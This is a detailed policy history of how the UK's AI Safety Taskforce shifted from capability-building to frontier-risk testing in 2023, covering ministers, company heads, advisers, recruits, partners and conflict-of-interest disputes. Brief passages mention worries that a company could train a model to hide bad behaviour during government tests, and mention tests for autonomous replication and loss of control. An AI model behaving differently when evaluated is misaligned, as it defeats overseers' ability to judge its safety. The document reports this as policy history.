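The Taskforce was already ten weeks old when Sunak met company heads in May 2023, so The New York Times is wrong to date the institute's beginning to that meeting. Its account better explains the origin of the safety mission, which ministers had barely begun to describe in April.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) correctly places the Taskforce before the meeting. The one-month gap it gives is right for the announcement of the £100 million, but the Taskforce was first announced six weeks before that. The article is more misleading about what existed in May. It describes a team of officials who could test the companies' models for dangers, but the Taskforce still had no chair. When Hogarth arrived in June, he found only one frontier AI researcher, Rajkumar, in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants.

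Dunn gives a third account, in which the companies reached Sunak earlier. Henry de Zoete, a veteran of the Vote Leave campaign who had worked with Sam Altman in Silicon Valley, came to Downing Street in 2022. He told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand their own models. De Zoete then arranged for the British government to get the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing voice deepfake.

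If those meetings came before 13 March, company heads could have prompted the Taskforce after all. But Dunn gives no date for the briefing, and "early 2023" could mean before or after the announcement. *Henry De Zoete*, the UK government's official biography, says he began work as the prime minister's AI adviser in 2023, so he either held some other post first or arrived later than Dunn says. It credits him with leading the work to set up the institute, which he now directs, but gives no details about the Taskforce. If Sunak had already heard the warning that the companies didn't understand their models, his government left it out of the Taskforce's first remit.

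Dunn also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, warned a Cabinet Office minister about superintelligence shortly after ChatGPT came out. Hinton did not leave Google until spring 2023, so if the meeting happened when Dunn suggests, Hinton was still working for an AI developer at the time, although people tend to remember him as an independent critic.

Phillips's claim that worry about AI was the motive from the start is harder to test. Officials who feared superintelligence might have presented the Taskforce as a growth measure because ministers and the Treasury would find that easier to support, and government announcements would not show this. But Phillips was writing in October, after the unit had changed its name and purpose, and could easily have attributed the new motive to the earlier decision. The March and April texts are better evidence of what ministers had agreed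 to fund.

### Influence on the first Taskforce

Among outsiders, the AI Council has the strongest claim to have influenced the Taskforce's creation. Three months before the announcement, it sent ministers a memo asking for national capability, which they put at the centre of the first remit. But the idea was not very distinctive. The government had used an "own, collaborate, access" framework for important technologies since 2021, and ChatGPT's success gave it an obvious reason to apply that framework to language models. The council's account of its memo also comes from a briefing in which it was offering its services to the Taskforce. The memo probably helped, but ministers might well have acted without it.

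The AI safety community's claim is weaker. The Future of Life Institute's open letter came out on 22 March, too late to affect the first announcement. But it came a month before the £100 million announcement, and ministers added safety to the remit in between. Ritchie and colleagues note that Hogarth signed the letter, as did the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and the head of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. However, the signatories wanted a six-month pause, strict certification and new regulators, and ministers included none of these in the April plan. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 the day after the March announcement, which gave people a new reason to talk about safety.

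Clifford and Rajkumar had the access that the letter's signatories lacked, but neither was clearly an outsider. Clifford had a private business but also held a public appointment at ARIA, and from 24 April he formally advised the government. Rajkumar was a civil servant for at least part of the period.

Arguably, Rajkumar should still count as outside influence. He learned about language models in university laboratories, one of his supervisors was an alignment researcher, and almost nobody else in the department could judge what such researchers were proposing. New recruits often bring ideas into government with them, and a search limited to memos and meetings will miss those ideas.

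Nearly all expertise in government comes from outside it. Treasury economists learned economics at university, but few people would call the Budget the work of academics. Once Rajkumar took the job, ministers could direct, overrule or ignore him, and his advice carried weight because Donelan had chosen to listen to it. He was therefore acting as an official, even when the ideas he acted on came from outside government.

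Outsiders could still have influenced the government through Hogarth's appointment, for instance by recommending him to Donelan or paying his salary. Hogarth credits Donelan herself with recruiting him.

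## The Taskforce's turn to safety, May to September 2023

In April 2023 ministers planned to spend the Taskforce's £100 million on infrastructure for foundation models and on AI for public services. By September its chair was hiring researchers to find out whether new models could make cyberattacks and biological threats worse. Most of the change happened between 24 May, when Rishi Sunak met three company heads, and 18 June, when Ian Hogarth was announced as chair.

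### The pause letter and Sunak's change of tone

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. A week later it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023). The heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

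Critics of the government in Westminster could now cite the letter. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, used it in a Commons debate to argue that companies should have to show that their systems were safe.

The letter's effect on Sunak is harder to see. Dragoș Tudorache, who was helping to steer the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after the letter, and that everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel" until then. Tudorache has the order of events right, but he was speaking in October as a defender of the EU's stricter approach, and much else had happened between the letter and Sunak's change of tone. For example, Geoffrey Hinton had resigned from Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers of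 AI.

Some officials were apparently worried too. On 13 May, LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023) repeated Stuart Russell's interview with The Times. Russell complained that ministers still favoured a light touch although civil servants had warned them that AI could come to threaten humanity's survival. He had advised Downing Street, so he may well have known what officials were saying. If he was right, ministers were hearing this argument from their own staff before the company heads came to make it together.

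Five days later, at the G7 summit in Japan, Sunak told reporters that countries must develop AI "safely and securely and with guardrails in place". Bloomberg's *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation* (2023) presented this as a sign that some leaders were getting nervous. Sunak had started to sound more cautious six days before the meeting in Downing Street and twelve days before the extinction statement came out, though "guardrails" is a mild word that a minister could use about almost any technology.

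### The meeting of 24 May

On 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Chloe Smith, standing in for Michelle Donelan as technology secretary, joined them. The best record of the meeting is their joint statement, published that day as the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and voluntary safety measures that the developers might take. The company heads agreed to work closely with the Taskforce, which would "advance approaches to AI safety" that could inform other countries.

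That was a bigger role in safety than ministers had given the Taskforce in April, but its original purpose remained. The promise to work with the Taskforce directly followed a sentence about using AI to improve public services. Two days later Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, and they discussed opportunities for growth in the industry, according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023).

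TIME gave a more dramatic account in January 2025. It reported that after some polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his three visitors by saying he wanted to discuss the risks of AI. Two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that he asked the visitors why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The declaration can only be the extinction statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, which published it on 30 May, after the meeting.

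| TIME's account of the meeting | Evidence from 2023 | How far it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak raised the dangers of AI | The joint statement lists existential threats among the topics | Well supported, though not the detail that he surprised his visitors |
| He asked why the three had signed the extinction statement | The statement came out six days later | Possible only if he knew of it before publication |
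| He invited them to a summit planned for November | The joint statement covers international collaboration but no summit; Sunak announced one in June | Possible, but unconfirmed |
| Each agreed to give the government access to models before release | The joint statement has only a general promise of cooperation; Sunak announced access on 12 June | Probably an agreement in principle at most |

The problem with the dates does not rule out the story about the statement. The center checked signatures by email or personal contact, so it was collecting them before it published anything, and all three company heads were on the list from the first day. They could easily have signed by 24 May, and Sunak could have heard about the statement from one of the companies or from an adviser. TIME's sources, recalling events from some twenty months earlier, may also have confused the meeting with the following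 week, when Sunak talked about the same comparison in public. There is no good way to choose between these explanations, but in either case the published statement cannot have prompted the meeting.

Accounts also differ on whose idea the summit was. Ritchie and colleagues write that the company heads argued that Britain could lead an international summit on AI governance, whereas TIME reports that Sunak invited them to one his government was already planning. Both could have happened in the same conversation, but if the company heads suggested it first, then one of Sunak's main reasons for needing a serious safety programme by November came from developers. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had already proposed a global summit on the ethics of AI.

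### The extinction statement

In a single sentence, the statement's signatories called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 of them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell, along with professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology. Executives from Microsoft signed, but no leader of Meta did.

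In the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers said they hoped to bring the risk of extinction from AI "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without looking foolish. Sunak was discussing it publicly within the day. He shared the statement on Twitter, and STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* quotes him telling broadcasters that he wanted people to be reassured. He also said that he had met the heads of the major AI companies "last week" to discuss guardrails, which confirms that the meeting came before the statement.

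The nonprofit organised the statement, and many of the best-known signatories were independent academics, but the company heads' names probably counted for more in Downing Street. The New York Times presented the statement as a warning from industry leaders about the technology they were building, and if TIME's sources are right, Sunak was struck that these three men had signed it. A prime minister would find it much harder to ignore a company head who says his own product might contribute to human extinction than a nonprofit that exists to warn about AI, even if the company head's warning also advertises how powerful the product could become.

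The March letter can be roughly compared with the May statement. Both came from nonprofits and were backed by famous academics, and the letter got at least three times as many signatures, but the heads of the three leading developers did not sign it. Ministers went ahead with their white paper and then gave the Taskforce a remit that was mostly about national capability. The company heads did sign the May statement, and Sunak responded to it the same day.

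The comparison is imperfect, because a government that endorsed the March letter would have had to confront the whole industry, whereas Sunak could endorse the May statement without committing himself to anything. By late May he had also met the company heads, and the press had spent two months covering the dangers of AI.

The statement was too vague to explain what the government went on to build. It did not mention testing models or Britain. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the press release that it was not too early to "set up institutions", but he gave no design for one. The joint statement of 24 May had already put existential threats on the agenda and given the Taskforce a role in safety.

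Some people at the time thought the statement had done more. On 7 June the legal scholar Albert Sanchez Graells (2023) wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. He pointed to the center's statement and then to Sunak's hope that Britain would lead on global rules. Both were public, but developers had also briefed the government privately, which Dunn uncovered only in 2026. Those briefings suggest that the company heads were able to warn the government without a nonprofit's help. The center added a text that rival companies would sign together in public, which made it easier for Sunak to talk openly about extinction without sounding eccentric.

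### The summit and the promise of access

In early June Sunak went to Washington and promoted his plan for a global summit on AI. He stood near President Biden in the White House and said they had agreed to work together on AI safety. Speaking there helped him present Britain as the leader, though Sanchez Graells thought Sunak had limited success persuading the Americans.

Sunak also had diplomatic reasons to focus on the most extreme risks. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that the prime minister chose existential risk to avoid duplicating work under way in the G7 and elsewhere. The EU was already writing a broad AI law and most of the leading companies were American, so extreme risk was one of the few areas where Britain could still be first. Nonprofits and company heads did not have much to do with this reason for building a safety body, but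 Sunak could act on it only because both groups had made the subject credible.

Outside experts disagreed about what he should do. Many researchers and civil society leaders told ITPro Today that he was trying to court technology companies, and that talk of superintelligence would distract governments from existing problems. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, called for democratic regulation and independent oversight. The government followed the experts whose concerns it could address without a new law. Companies were divided too. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that the emphasis on safety was "putting people off AI."

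On 12 June Sunak told a technology conference in London that the pioneers of AI were warning about "the most extreme risks of all". He announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models "for research and safety purposes". This was the clearest break with the April plan, because a unit needs to see models before their release to find dangers in them, but not to buy AI for hospitals and schools.

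It isn't certain when the developers agreed to this. TIME's main account says they agreed at the May meeting, but its profile of Matt Clifford dates the deals to June. TIME also says the deals were made by "the institute", which did not yet exist. Most likely, the company heads agreed in general terms in May and their staff settled the wording over the next few weeks.

The government was becoming tougher on AI only in some respects. The day after the speech, Hayward (2023), in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, noted that officials had been briefing journalists about a harder line since the light-touch white paper in March. Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", but he proposed no regulation of frontier models that summer, and access to them still depended on the companies' goodwill.

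### Ian Hogarth

The government named Hogarth chair six days after the speech. He had studied engineering at Cambridge, specialising in machine learning for his master's degree, and in 2007 he co-founded Songkick, a live music service. He later became a technology investor, with stakes in more than fifty AI companies, and from 2018 he co-wrote the *State of AI* report, an annual survey of the field. He therefore knew the industry well, but he had never worked for an AI developer or as a professional safety researcher.

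In April 2023 the Financial Times published his essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", in which he warned that the competition to build such systems might end in human extinction. He argued that regulation might be justified and wrote, "We are not powerless to slow down this race". He wrote the essay as an outside advocate and joined the government about nine weeks later, when he took the job.

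Little is public about how ministers chose Hogarth. Sunak and Smith announced his appointment while Donelan was away. Hogarth did not say in the Taskforce's first progress report who had recruited him. Clifford, who was advising the Taskforce until it had a chair, is an obvious candidate, but that is a guess. Ministers may also have liked Hogarth's resemblance to Kate Bingham of the Vaccine Taskforce. They may have been looking for an investor who understood AI, rather than one who feared it.

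Even so, they almost certainly knew Hogarth's views. Nobody who wanted a low-profile procurement unit would have picked him after that essay, so his appointment is good evidence that Sunak had already decided to put safety first. It is weaker evidence that the essay helped Sunak decide. By 18 June Sunak had promised a summit and obtained the developers' agreement on access, and Hogarth's job was to build an organisation to carry out those promises.

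Hogarth pushed the unit further in the same direction as soon as he arrived. On Twitter he asked AI specialists and safety researchers around the world to get in touch, writing, "We have £100m to spend on AI safety". He overstated the safety budget, because the Taskforce also had to pay for its other work in the public sector, but the appeal was an effective way to reach the people he wanted. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum with no connection to the Taskforce reposted it as *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, adding that Hogarth seemed to take existential risks seriously.

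Hogarth's appointment is therefore the best example from these months of an outsider's ideas changing the Taskforce, though they changed it because the prime minister had put him in charge. Ministers had originally left the unit to decide its own mission, but in September Hogarth said its mission was "given to us by the Prime Minister" and was to build a research team that could evaluate risks at the frontier of AI. He had reason to present his plans as Sunak's, since a new unit does better in Whitehall with the prime minister's name attached, but the June speech suggests that he was largely telling the truth.

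On 5 July Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic, Whittlestone's co-author in 2021, also published a proposal for the Taskforce. According to *On the UK Summit*, a later blog post, he wanted it to prioritise evaluating frontier models. Hogarth described a very similar mission in September. But the government had secured access for safety research before Clark published, so he probably helped narrow an existing plan.

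### What the developers refused

When Sunak announced "early or priority access", a small team in Downing Street was still working out what the phrase meant. TIME reports that the team had negotiated the wording with the developers but not the technical details. Officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With the weights, the government could have examined a model's inner workings and run the model on its own secure computers, where testers could ask about classified subjects such as nuclear secrets.

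The developers refused to hand over the weights, which were their most valuable property. They feared that giving them to one government would make it hard to refuse others, including undemocratic ones. They had also spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from hackers. Officials soon realised that they could run their planned tests by typing questions into a model as an ordinary user would. They dropped the request and admitted privately that it had been a mistake.

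That left the testers working on computers owned by the companies they were testing. Some researchers worried that a company could watch the evaluations and train its model to hide bad behaviour in just those tests. Under the compromise, the developers agreed not to keep logs of the government's tests or make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers kept classified information out of their questions. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that they got around this restriction by asking about a harmless virus, because a model that gives expert help with one could do the same for a dangerous one.

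Academics and nonprofits could offer the government methods, staff and arguments, but not unreleased models. Officials concluded that it was better to keep companies cooperative than to press for more access and risk losing it altogether. The government still depended on the companies in September 2026, when AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

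### The new name

On 7 September 2023 the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth announced the change in the progress report, citing the risks of the frontier systems that the unit wanted to test. He wrote that a model close to human ability at writing software could make cyberattacks more dangerous, and that one better at modelling biology could add to biological threats.

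The Taskforce changed its name eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, when most of the decisions behind the change had already been made. The government had its access agreement and a date for the summit, and the Taskforce had begun to build a research team. Hogarth argued that government needed such a team because a "neutral third party" had to develop the tests, or the companies would be "marking their own homework". He also wrote that the companies had committed to "deep model access", so his researchers would not be constrained. That was a generous description, since Sunak had worded the promise as "early or priority access" and it did not include the model weights.

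## The Taskforce's advisory board, researchers and partner organisations

By July 2023 the Taskforce had money, a promise of access to unreleased models and a chair, Hogarth, who wanted to test them, but almost nobody who could do the testing. Although outside researchers had played little part in the decision to create the Taskforce, Hogarth could not staff it without them. Over the next few months he brought them in as advisers, employees and partners.

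### The seven advisers

On 7 September 2023, in the Taskforce's first progress report, Hogarth named the first members of its External Advisory Board.

| Member | Post in September 2023 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the University of Montreal; scientific director of Mila | AI research, including safety |
| Paul Christiano | Head of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) | AI safety research |
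| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | National security |
| Matt Collins | Deputy national security adviser | National security |
| Alex van Someren | Chief scientific adviser for national security; formerly a technology investor | National security |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | General practitioner and senior figure in British medical bodies | Medicine |
| Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | Prime minister's joint representative for the AI Safety Summit; chair of ARIA | Technology investment |

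Of the board's seven members, only Bengio and Christiano were AI researchers from outside government and AI developers. Christiano had specialised in AI safety for years. Bengio was known for his work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, and turned to safety later. Keast-Butler, Collins and van Someren were serving national security officials, and Clifford held two public appointments, so four of the seven had government roles.

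The AI safety community therefore did not control the board. But Bengio and Christiano were the only members who had spent their careers studying AI models, and they did not represent the range of opinion in their field. Both had co-written Shevlane and colleagues' paper on extreme risks that May. The board had no sceptical AI researcher for a security official to consult if they doubted, for example, that a model could copy itself onto other computers.

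The board's job was to advise. BusinessCloud, a business news site, reported that members would share "evidence-based advice" in their own fields. Ministers said in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, a written statement of 19 September 2023, that members would "guide and shape" the Taskforce's work. Neither ministers nor Hogarth mentioned the board having a vote, a veto or any control over money. Hogarth reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The unit's director was Ollie Ilott, a civil servant who had run the domestic policy side of Sunak's private office.

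There is hardly any evidence that the board changed a decision. Hogarth announced it on the same day as the unit's new name, first research director and first partners, so the members came too late to affect those choices unless they had been advising him informally over the summer. He thanked them for their support over the past year in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), but he did not credit them with a particular decision in any of his first four reports. Christiano reviewed the government's October discussion paper, and Bengio went on to chair the international scientific report on AI risks, but neither role required a seat on the board. The security officials could have had more influence than either of them without any public record of it.

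The choice of members drew criticism within a week. When Hogarth gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) inquiry on 12 September, Baroness Harding asked him why the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She compared it with the 1980s inquiry into embryo research, whose chair, Mary Warnock, was a philosopher and not a biologist. Hogarth asked for patience because he had been in the job for only 11 weeks, and pointed to Stokes-Lampard, who could describe what happens when patients diagnose themselves with ChatGPT. He called the order of work "a sequencing challenge" and said security came first because people "inside the frontier community" had started to warn about cyberattacks and biology. That fairly describes where the priorities came from, though "the frontier community" includes developers' staff as well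 as independent researchers.

Ministers also disbanded the AI Council on 7 July, less than a month after Blair and Hague had called for its abolition. On 9 September, two days after Hogarth announced his board, they disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose remit covered the benefits of data and AI for society as well as the economy. Both dates come from the same inquiry's report, the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). Ministers had given up two groups with broad remits and gained one that concentrated on security and frontier models, which is better evidence that their advice had narrowed than any single board member's biography.

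Some of the outsiders who lost influence still had access. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had sat on the AI Council, told the Lords that he had chaired a group for DSIT to feed ideas into the Taskforce. One idea was to work closely with the call centres that handle the public's dealings with government. Hogarth had made that sort of project a second priority. Lawrence asked why the security work was not in the Ministry of Defence.

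### Recruiting the researchers

Hogarth measured progress by his researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. In June 2023 the total was three, all of them Rajkumar's. By early September Hogarth claimed more than 50 years, which he told the Lords came from ten people. In the second progress report, on 30 October, he put the total at 150. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers with 168 years of experience between them. By May 2024 there were more than 30 technical researchers.

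The team grew fast, but its total years of experience are a rough guide to what it could do. One professor adds as many years as several recent graduates, and Hogarth never said whether he counted part-time staff in full. Growth slowed sharply after October, with the total rising by only 18 years in about three months.

Pay was the main obstacle to recruitment. Hogarth told the Lords that the people he wanted could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in October. Recruiting on mission mostly attracts people who already believe in it, and the Taskforce's mission was to find out whether AI could cause severe harm. The pay gap alone could therefore have filled the Taskforce with members of the AI safety community, whether or not anyone intended it.

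Hogarth named five former employers of the first recruits. Two were companies, Microsoft and DeepMind. The other three specialise in AI safety: the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. He didn't say how many recruits came from each, so his list doesn't show what share of the team came from nonprofits.

The origins of the senior technical people are clearer.

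| Person | Last main employer | Kind | Role in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Cambridge (doctoral student) | University | Adviser to the technology secretary; helped with the first hiring |
| Yarin Gal | Oxford | University | Research director from September 2023; kept his Oxford post |
| David Krueger | Cambridge | University | Consultant on the research programme, September 2023 to early 2024 |
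| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Developer | Joined October 2023; chief technology officer by May 2024 |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence | Nonprofit | Research director, October 2023 to early 2024 |
| Chris Summerfield | Oxford | University | Research director for societal impacts, announced February 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | Developer | Research director, announced February 2024 |

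Four of the seven came from universities, two from developers and one from a nonprofit. By February 2024 Krueger and Chowdhury had left, and Hogarth presented four people as the leading experts: Gal and Summerfield from Oxford, and Leung and Irving from developers. None came from a nonprofit. This doesn't fit the idea that safety nonprofits took over the institute, but the groups overlapped. Leung and Irving had worked on safety or governance inside companies, and Summerfield had collaborated with DeepMind since it was a small start-up.

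Several of the early figures also knew each other. Krueger, one of Rajkumar's doctoral supervisors, had studied under Bengio at Mila, where Rajkumar had also worked. In July 2023 Rajkumar was helping Hogarth to hire, and by September Krueger was helping to plan the research and Bengio was on the board. Nobody has published evidence of who recommended whom, and some overlap was inevitable in such a small field, but one official with the right contacts could plausibly have helped bring in the others.

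Hogarth gave the most direct account of outside help. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area that autumn, he wrote that many people there had been "rooting for the Taskforce behind the scenes". He said that AI researchers had told their contacts to join, and that others had used up their goodwill with company heads to promote the Taskforce's work. He wrote this within weeks of the trip and had little reason to invent supporters. But he named nobody, and some of these supporters probably worked for developers.

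Chowdhury was the most prominent recruit from outside the AI safety community. She had led Twitter's team on the ethics of machine learning and helped to run a public event in Las Vegas where attendees tried to make chatbots misbehave. The Taskforce hired her partly to work on AI's effects on society, but by February she and Hogarth had agreed to find other ways to collaborate, in part so that she could concentrate on other projects. The work on societal effects continued under Summerfield after she left.

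### Geoffrey Irving's arrival and departure

Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind. When Hogarth and Rajkumar were first hiring, a potential recruit told them they might get good people but perhaps never someone like Irving. Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at the institute in April 2024.

Irving gave two main reasons in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. He also thought he could achieve more at the institute, because very few senior researchers did technical work connected to policy. He was uneasy that safety work inside a developer also speeds up AI, even though he thought the benefits often outweighed the risks. He asked many people for advice before deciding, and all but one told him to choose the institute.

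Irving's account is also rare evidence of how one recruit could change what a government body worked on. While considering the job, he asked what he would do, since other people were already handling evaluations. One person answered, "What do you think?", and Irving wrote a long list on a whiteboard. Soon after he arrived, the institute set up a team for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In his first few days, officials also asked him to check the technical wording of the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Irving did all this as an official, but he brought ideas he had developed at companies.

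In 2026, less than three years after leaving an AI developer for government, Irving announced that he was moving back to the Bay Area for family reasons. He planned to found a nonprofit for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and to remain an adviser to the institute. In *Reflections on AISI* he admitted that he had been wrong to think most technical safety research belonged inside AI companies. He blamed his "AI lab blinders" and wrote that company safety teams tend to choose from a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink.

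### The partner organisations

Hogarth started the research before he had built a full team. In September he announced partnerships with ARC Evals, Trail of Bits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for AI Safety, and said that the Taskforce would also work with Redwood Research and RAND. By the end of October he counted all six as partners and had added five more.

| Partner | What it is | What the Taskforce wanted from it |
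|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | AI safety nonprofit | Assess risks just beyond the current frontier before the summit |
| Redwood Research | AI safety nonprofit | Contribute to the same work |
| RAND | Policy research nonprofit | Contribute to the same work |
| Center for AI Safety | AI safety nonprofit | Connect the Taskforce with the wider scientific community |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Nonprofit that develops ways to govern technology | Second its two co-founders to help design tests of social effects |
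| Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity company | Study the cybersecurity risks of frontier AI |
| Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific | Companies | Study whether AI makes people more capable in specialised fields, and the weaknesses of current safeguards |
| Apollo Research | AI safety organisation | Study the loss of human control over AI |
| OpenMined | Nonprofit that builds open-source software for AI governance | Build infrastructure for safety research across governments and research groups |

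Four of the eleven partner organisations specialised in AI safety, four were commercial firms and three were other nonprofits. None developed frontier AI. The nonprofits' work extended beyond catastrophic risks, as the Collective Intelligence Project's founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, were to work on social effects. The partners also included former employees of developers, such as Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work at Trail of Bits and had earlier led the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, at OpenAI.

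The three companies that share a row in the table received contracts in October. They were to contribute findings to discussions with civil society groups, governments, AI companies and researchers, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks*. By February 2024 Hogarth had more than 20 partners, including Pattern Labs and FutureHouse, which were helping build the institute's tests.

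Hogarth announced the partnership with ARC Evals eight weeks before the government published its plans for the new institute, and the partnership helps to explain why those plans included tests for autonomous replication. OpenAI or Anthropic could have suggested such tests first, but by September the Taskforce could learn about them directly from the people who had developed them. This is the best example of outside researchers influencing what the British government tested, and it depended on a working relationship that provided more than a published paper could have.

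The influence of the partners' funders is harder to trace. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, an article hostile to the movement, put Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND at $25 million. The Citizens, a British nonprofit that does investigative journalism, wrote that ARC, the parent of ARC Evals, had received "extensive funding" from bodies connected to effective altruism, but it gave no amount and did not examine the other partners' funding. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of AI safety nonprofits, so it probably supported more of the partners.

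Open Philanthropy may have affected the government's options without speaking to a minister, by earlier funding a field that few others would fund. Hogarth needed organisations that could already test advanced models, and in 2023 he could choose only from those that somebody had paid for. However, a grant does not show that the funder chose the partner or directed its work for the government.

### Hogarth's investments

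Hogarth came to the job with shares in companies that the Taskforce might test or hire. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), an official register, four of his holdings fell directly within the Taskforce's scope:

- Anthropic
- Stability AI, which made openly available models
- Conjecture, an AI company whose head had signed the March pause letter
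- Lakera, a company that sells security for AI systems

He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged not to profit personally from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, although the department thought it was outside the Taskforce's scope.

The sales were at June 2023 prices, so Hogarth could not profit from anything that happened after he became chair. He agreed to stay out of procurement decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share inside information with his other businesses. He remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but agreed not to take part in its decisions about companies within the Taskforce's scope.

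The dispute was mostly about how little of this was public. At the September hearing the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked Hogarth how he was managing his conflicts of interest. He replied that he had gone through every investment with Sarah Munby, the department's permanent secretary, and joked that there was "definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then selling valuable shares. Stowell wrote to Munby for details ten days later. In her reply of 19 October, Munby (2023) said that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the measures to manage his conflicts, but that it was commercially sensitive and would stay private. She also wrote that they "are putting in place" measures for each holding, so the work was unfinished four months after his appointment.

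The Lords committee met Munby in private and was reassured. In its February 2024 report, it praised Hogarth for accepting a financial loss and said there was no suggestion of a link between his investments, his appointment and the change in government policy. But it also complained that the government had set no public deadline for completing the measures and had said too little about what they were. It recommended that anyone in a high-profile AI post should have to confirm publicly, within six months, that the measures were complete.

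Faculty, a company in which Hogarth had owned shares, won a Taskforce contract in October 2023. The register does not give the date he sold his shares, so it does not show whether he sold them before Faculty won the contract. Either way, the June price would have prevented him from profiting from the contract, and he had agreed to stay out of such decisions. These are good protections, but the department would have avoided the question by publishing the dates.

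It is also hard to say which way Hogarth's investments would have pushed him. Anthropic might have gained from a government that took frontier risks seriously and worked with the leading developers. Stability AI, by contrast, wanted the government to support open models well behind the frontier. Its head of public policy, Ben Brooks, argued for this while sitting beside Hogarth at the hearing, though he also welcomed Hogarth's appointment. Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" explains his priorities much better than his investments do.

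### The charges of capture

Shortly before the November summit, The Citizens claimed that the Taskforce was "riddled with conflicts of interest" and that effective altruism and large technology companies were steering Britain's attention towards distant dangers. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* is a shorter version of the same investigation, so it is not independent corroboration. Both texts cover Clifford, Bengio, Christiano and Krueger, but not the three security officials or Stokes-Lampard.

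The charge against Clifford was that Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two co-founders of Google's DeepMind, had invested in Entrepreneur First, the company he co-founded, in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022. The charge against Bengio was similar. Google had given or promised his institute, Mila, about $10 million since 2016, and he had co-founded Element AI, which ServiceNow, a supplier to the British government, bought in 2020. The Citizens asked whether these ties had played a role in his selection but offered no evidence that they had. Bengio had signed the March letter asking Google DeepMind and its rivals to pause their most advanced training, which weighs against the idea that he favoured Google.

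Krueger's funding came largely from organisations connected to effective altruism. The Citizens listed five grants totalling $2.34 million, including $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy, and said he had also helped Mila get a $2.4 million grant from the same funder. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" about $2.3 million, but university researchers usually spend grants of that size on students and equipment. The grants show that these funders valued his research, but not that he shared all their views or advised the Taskforce on their behalf.

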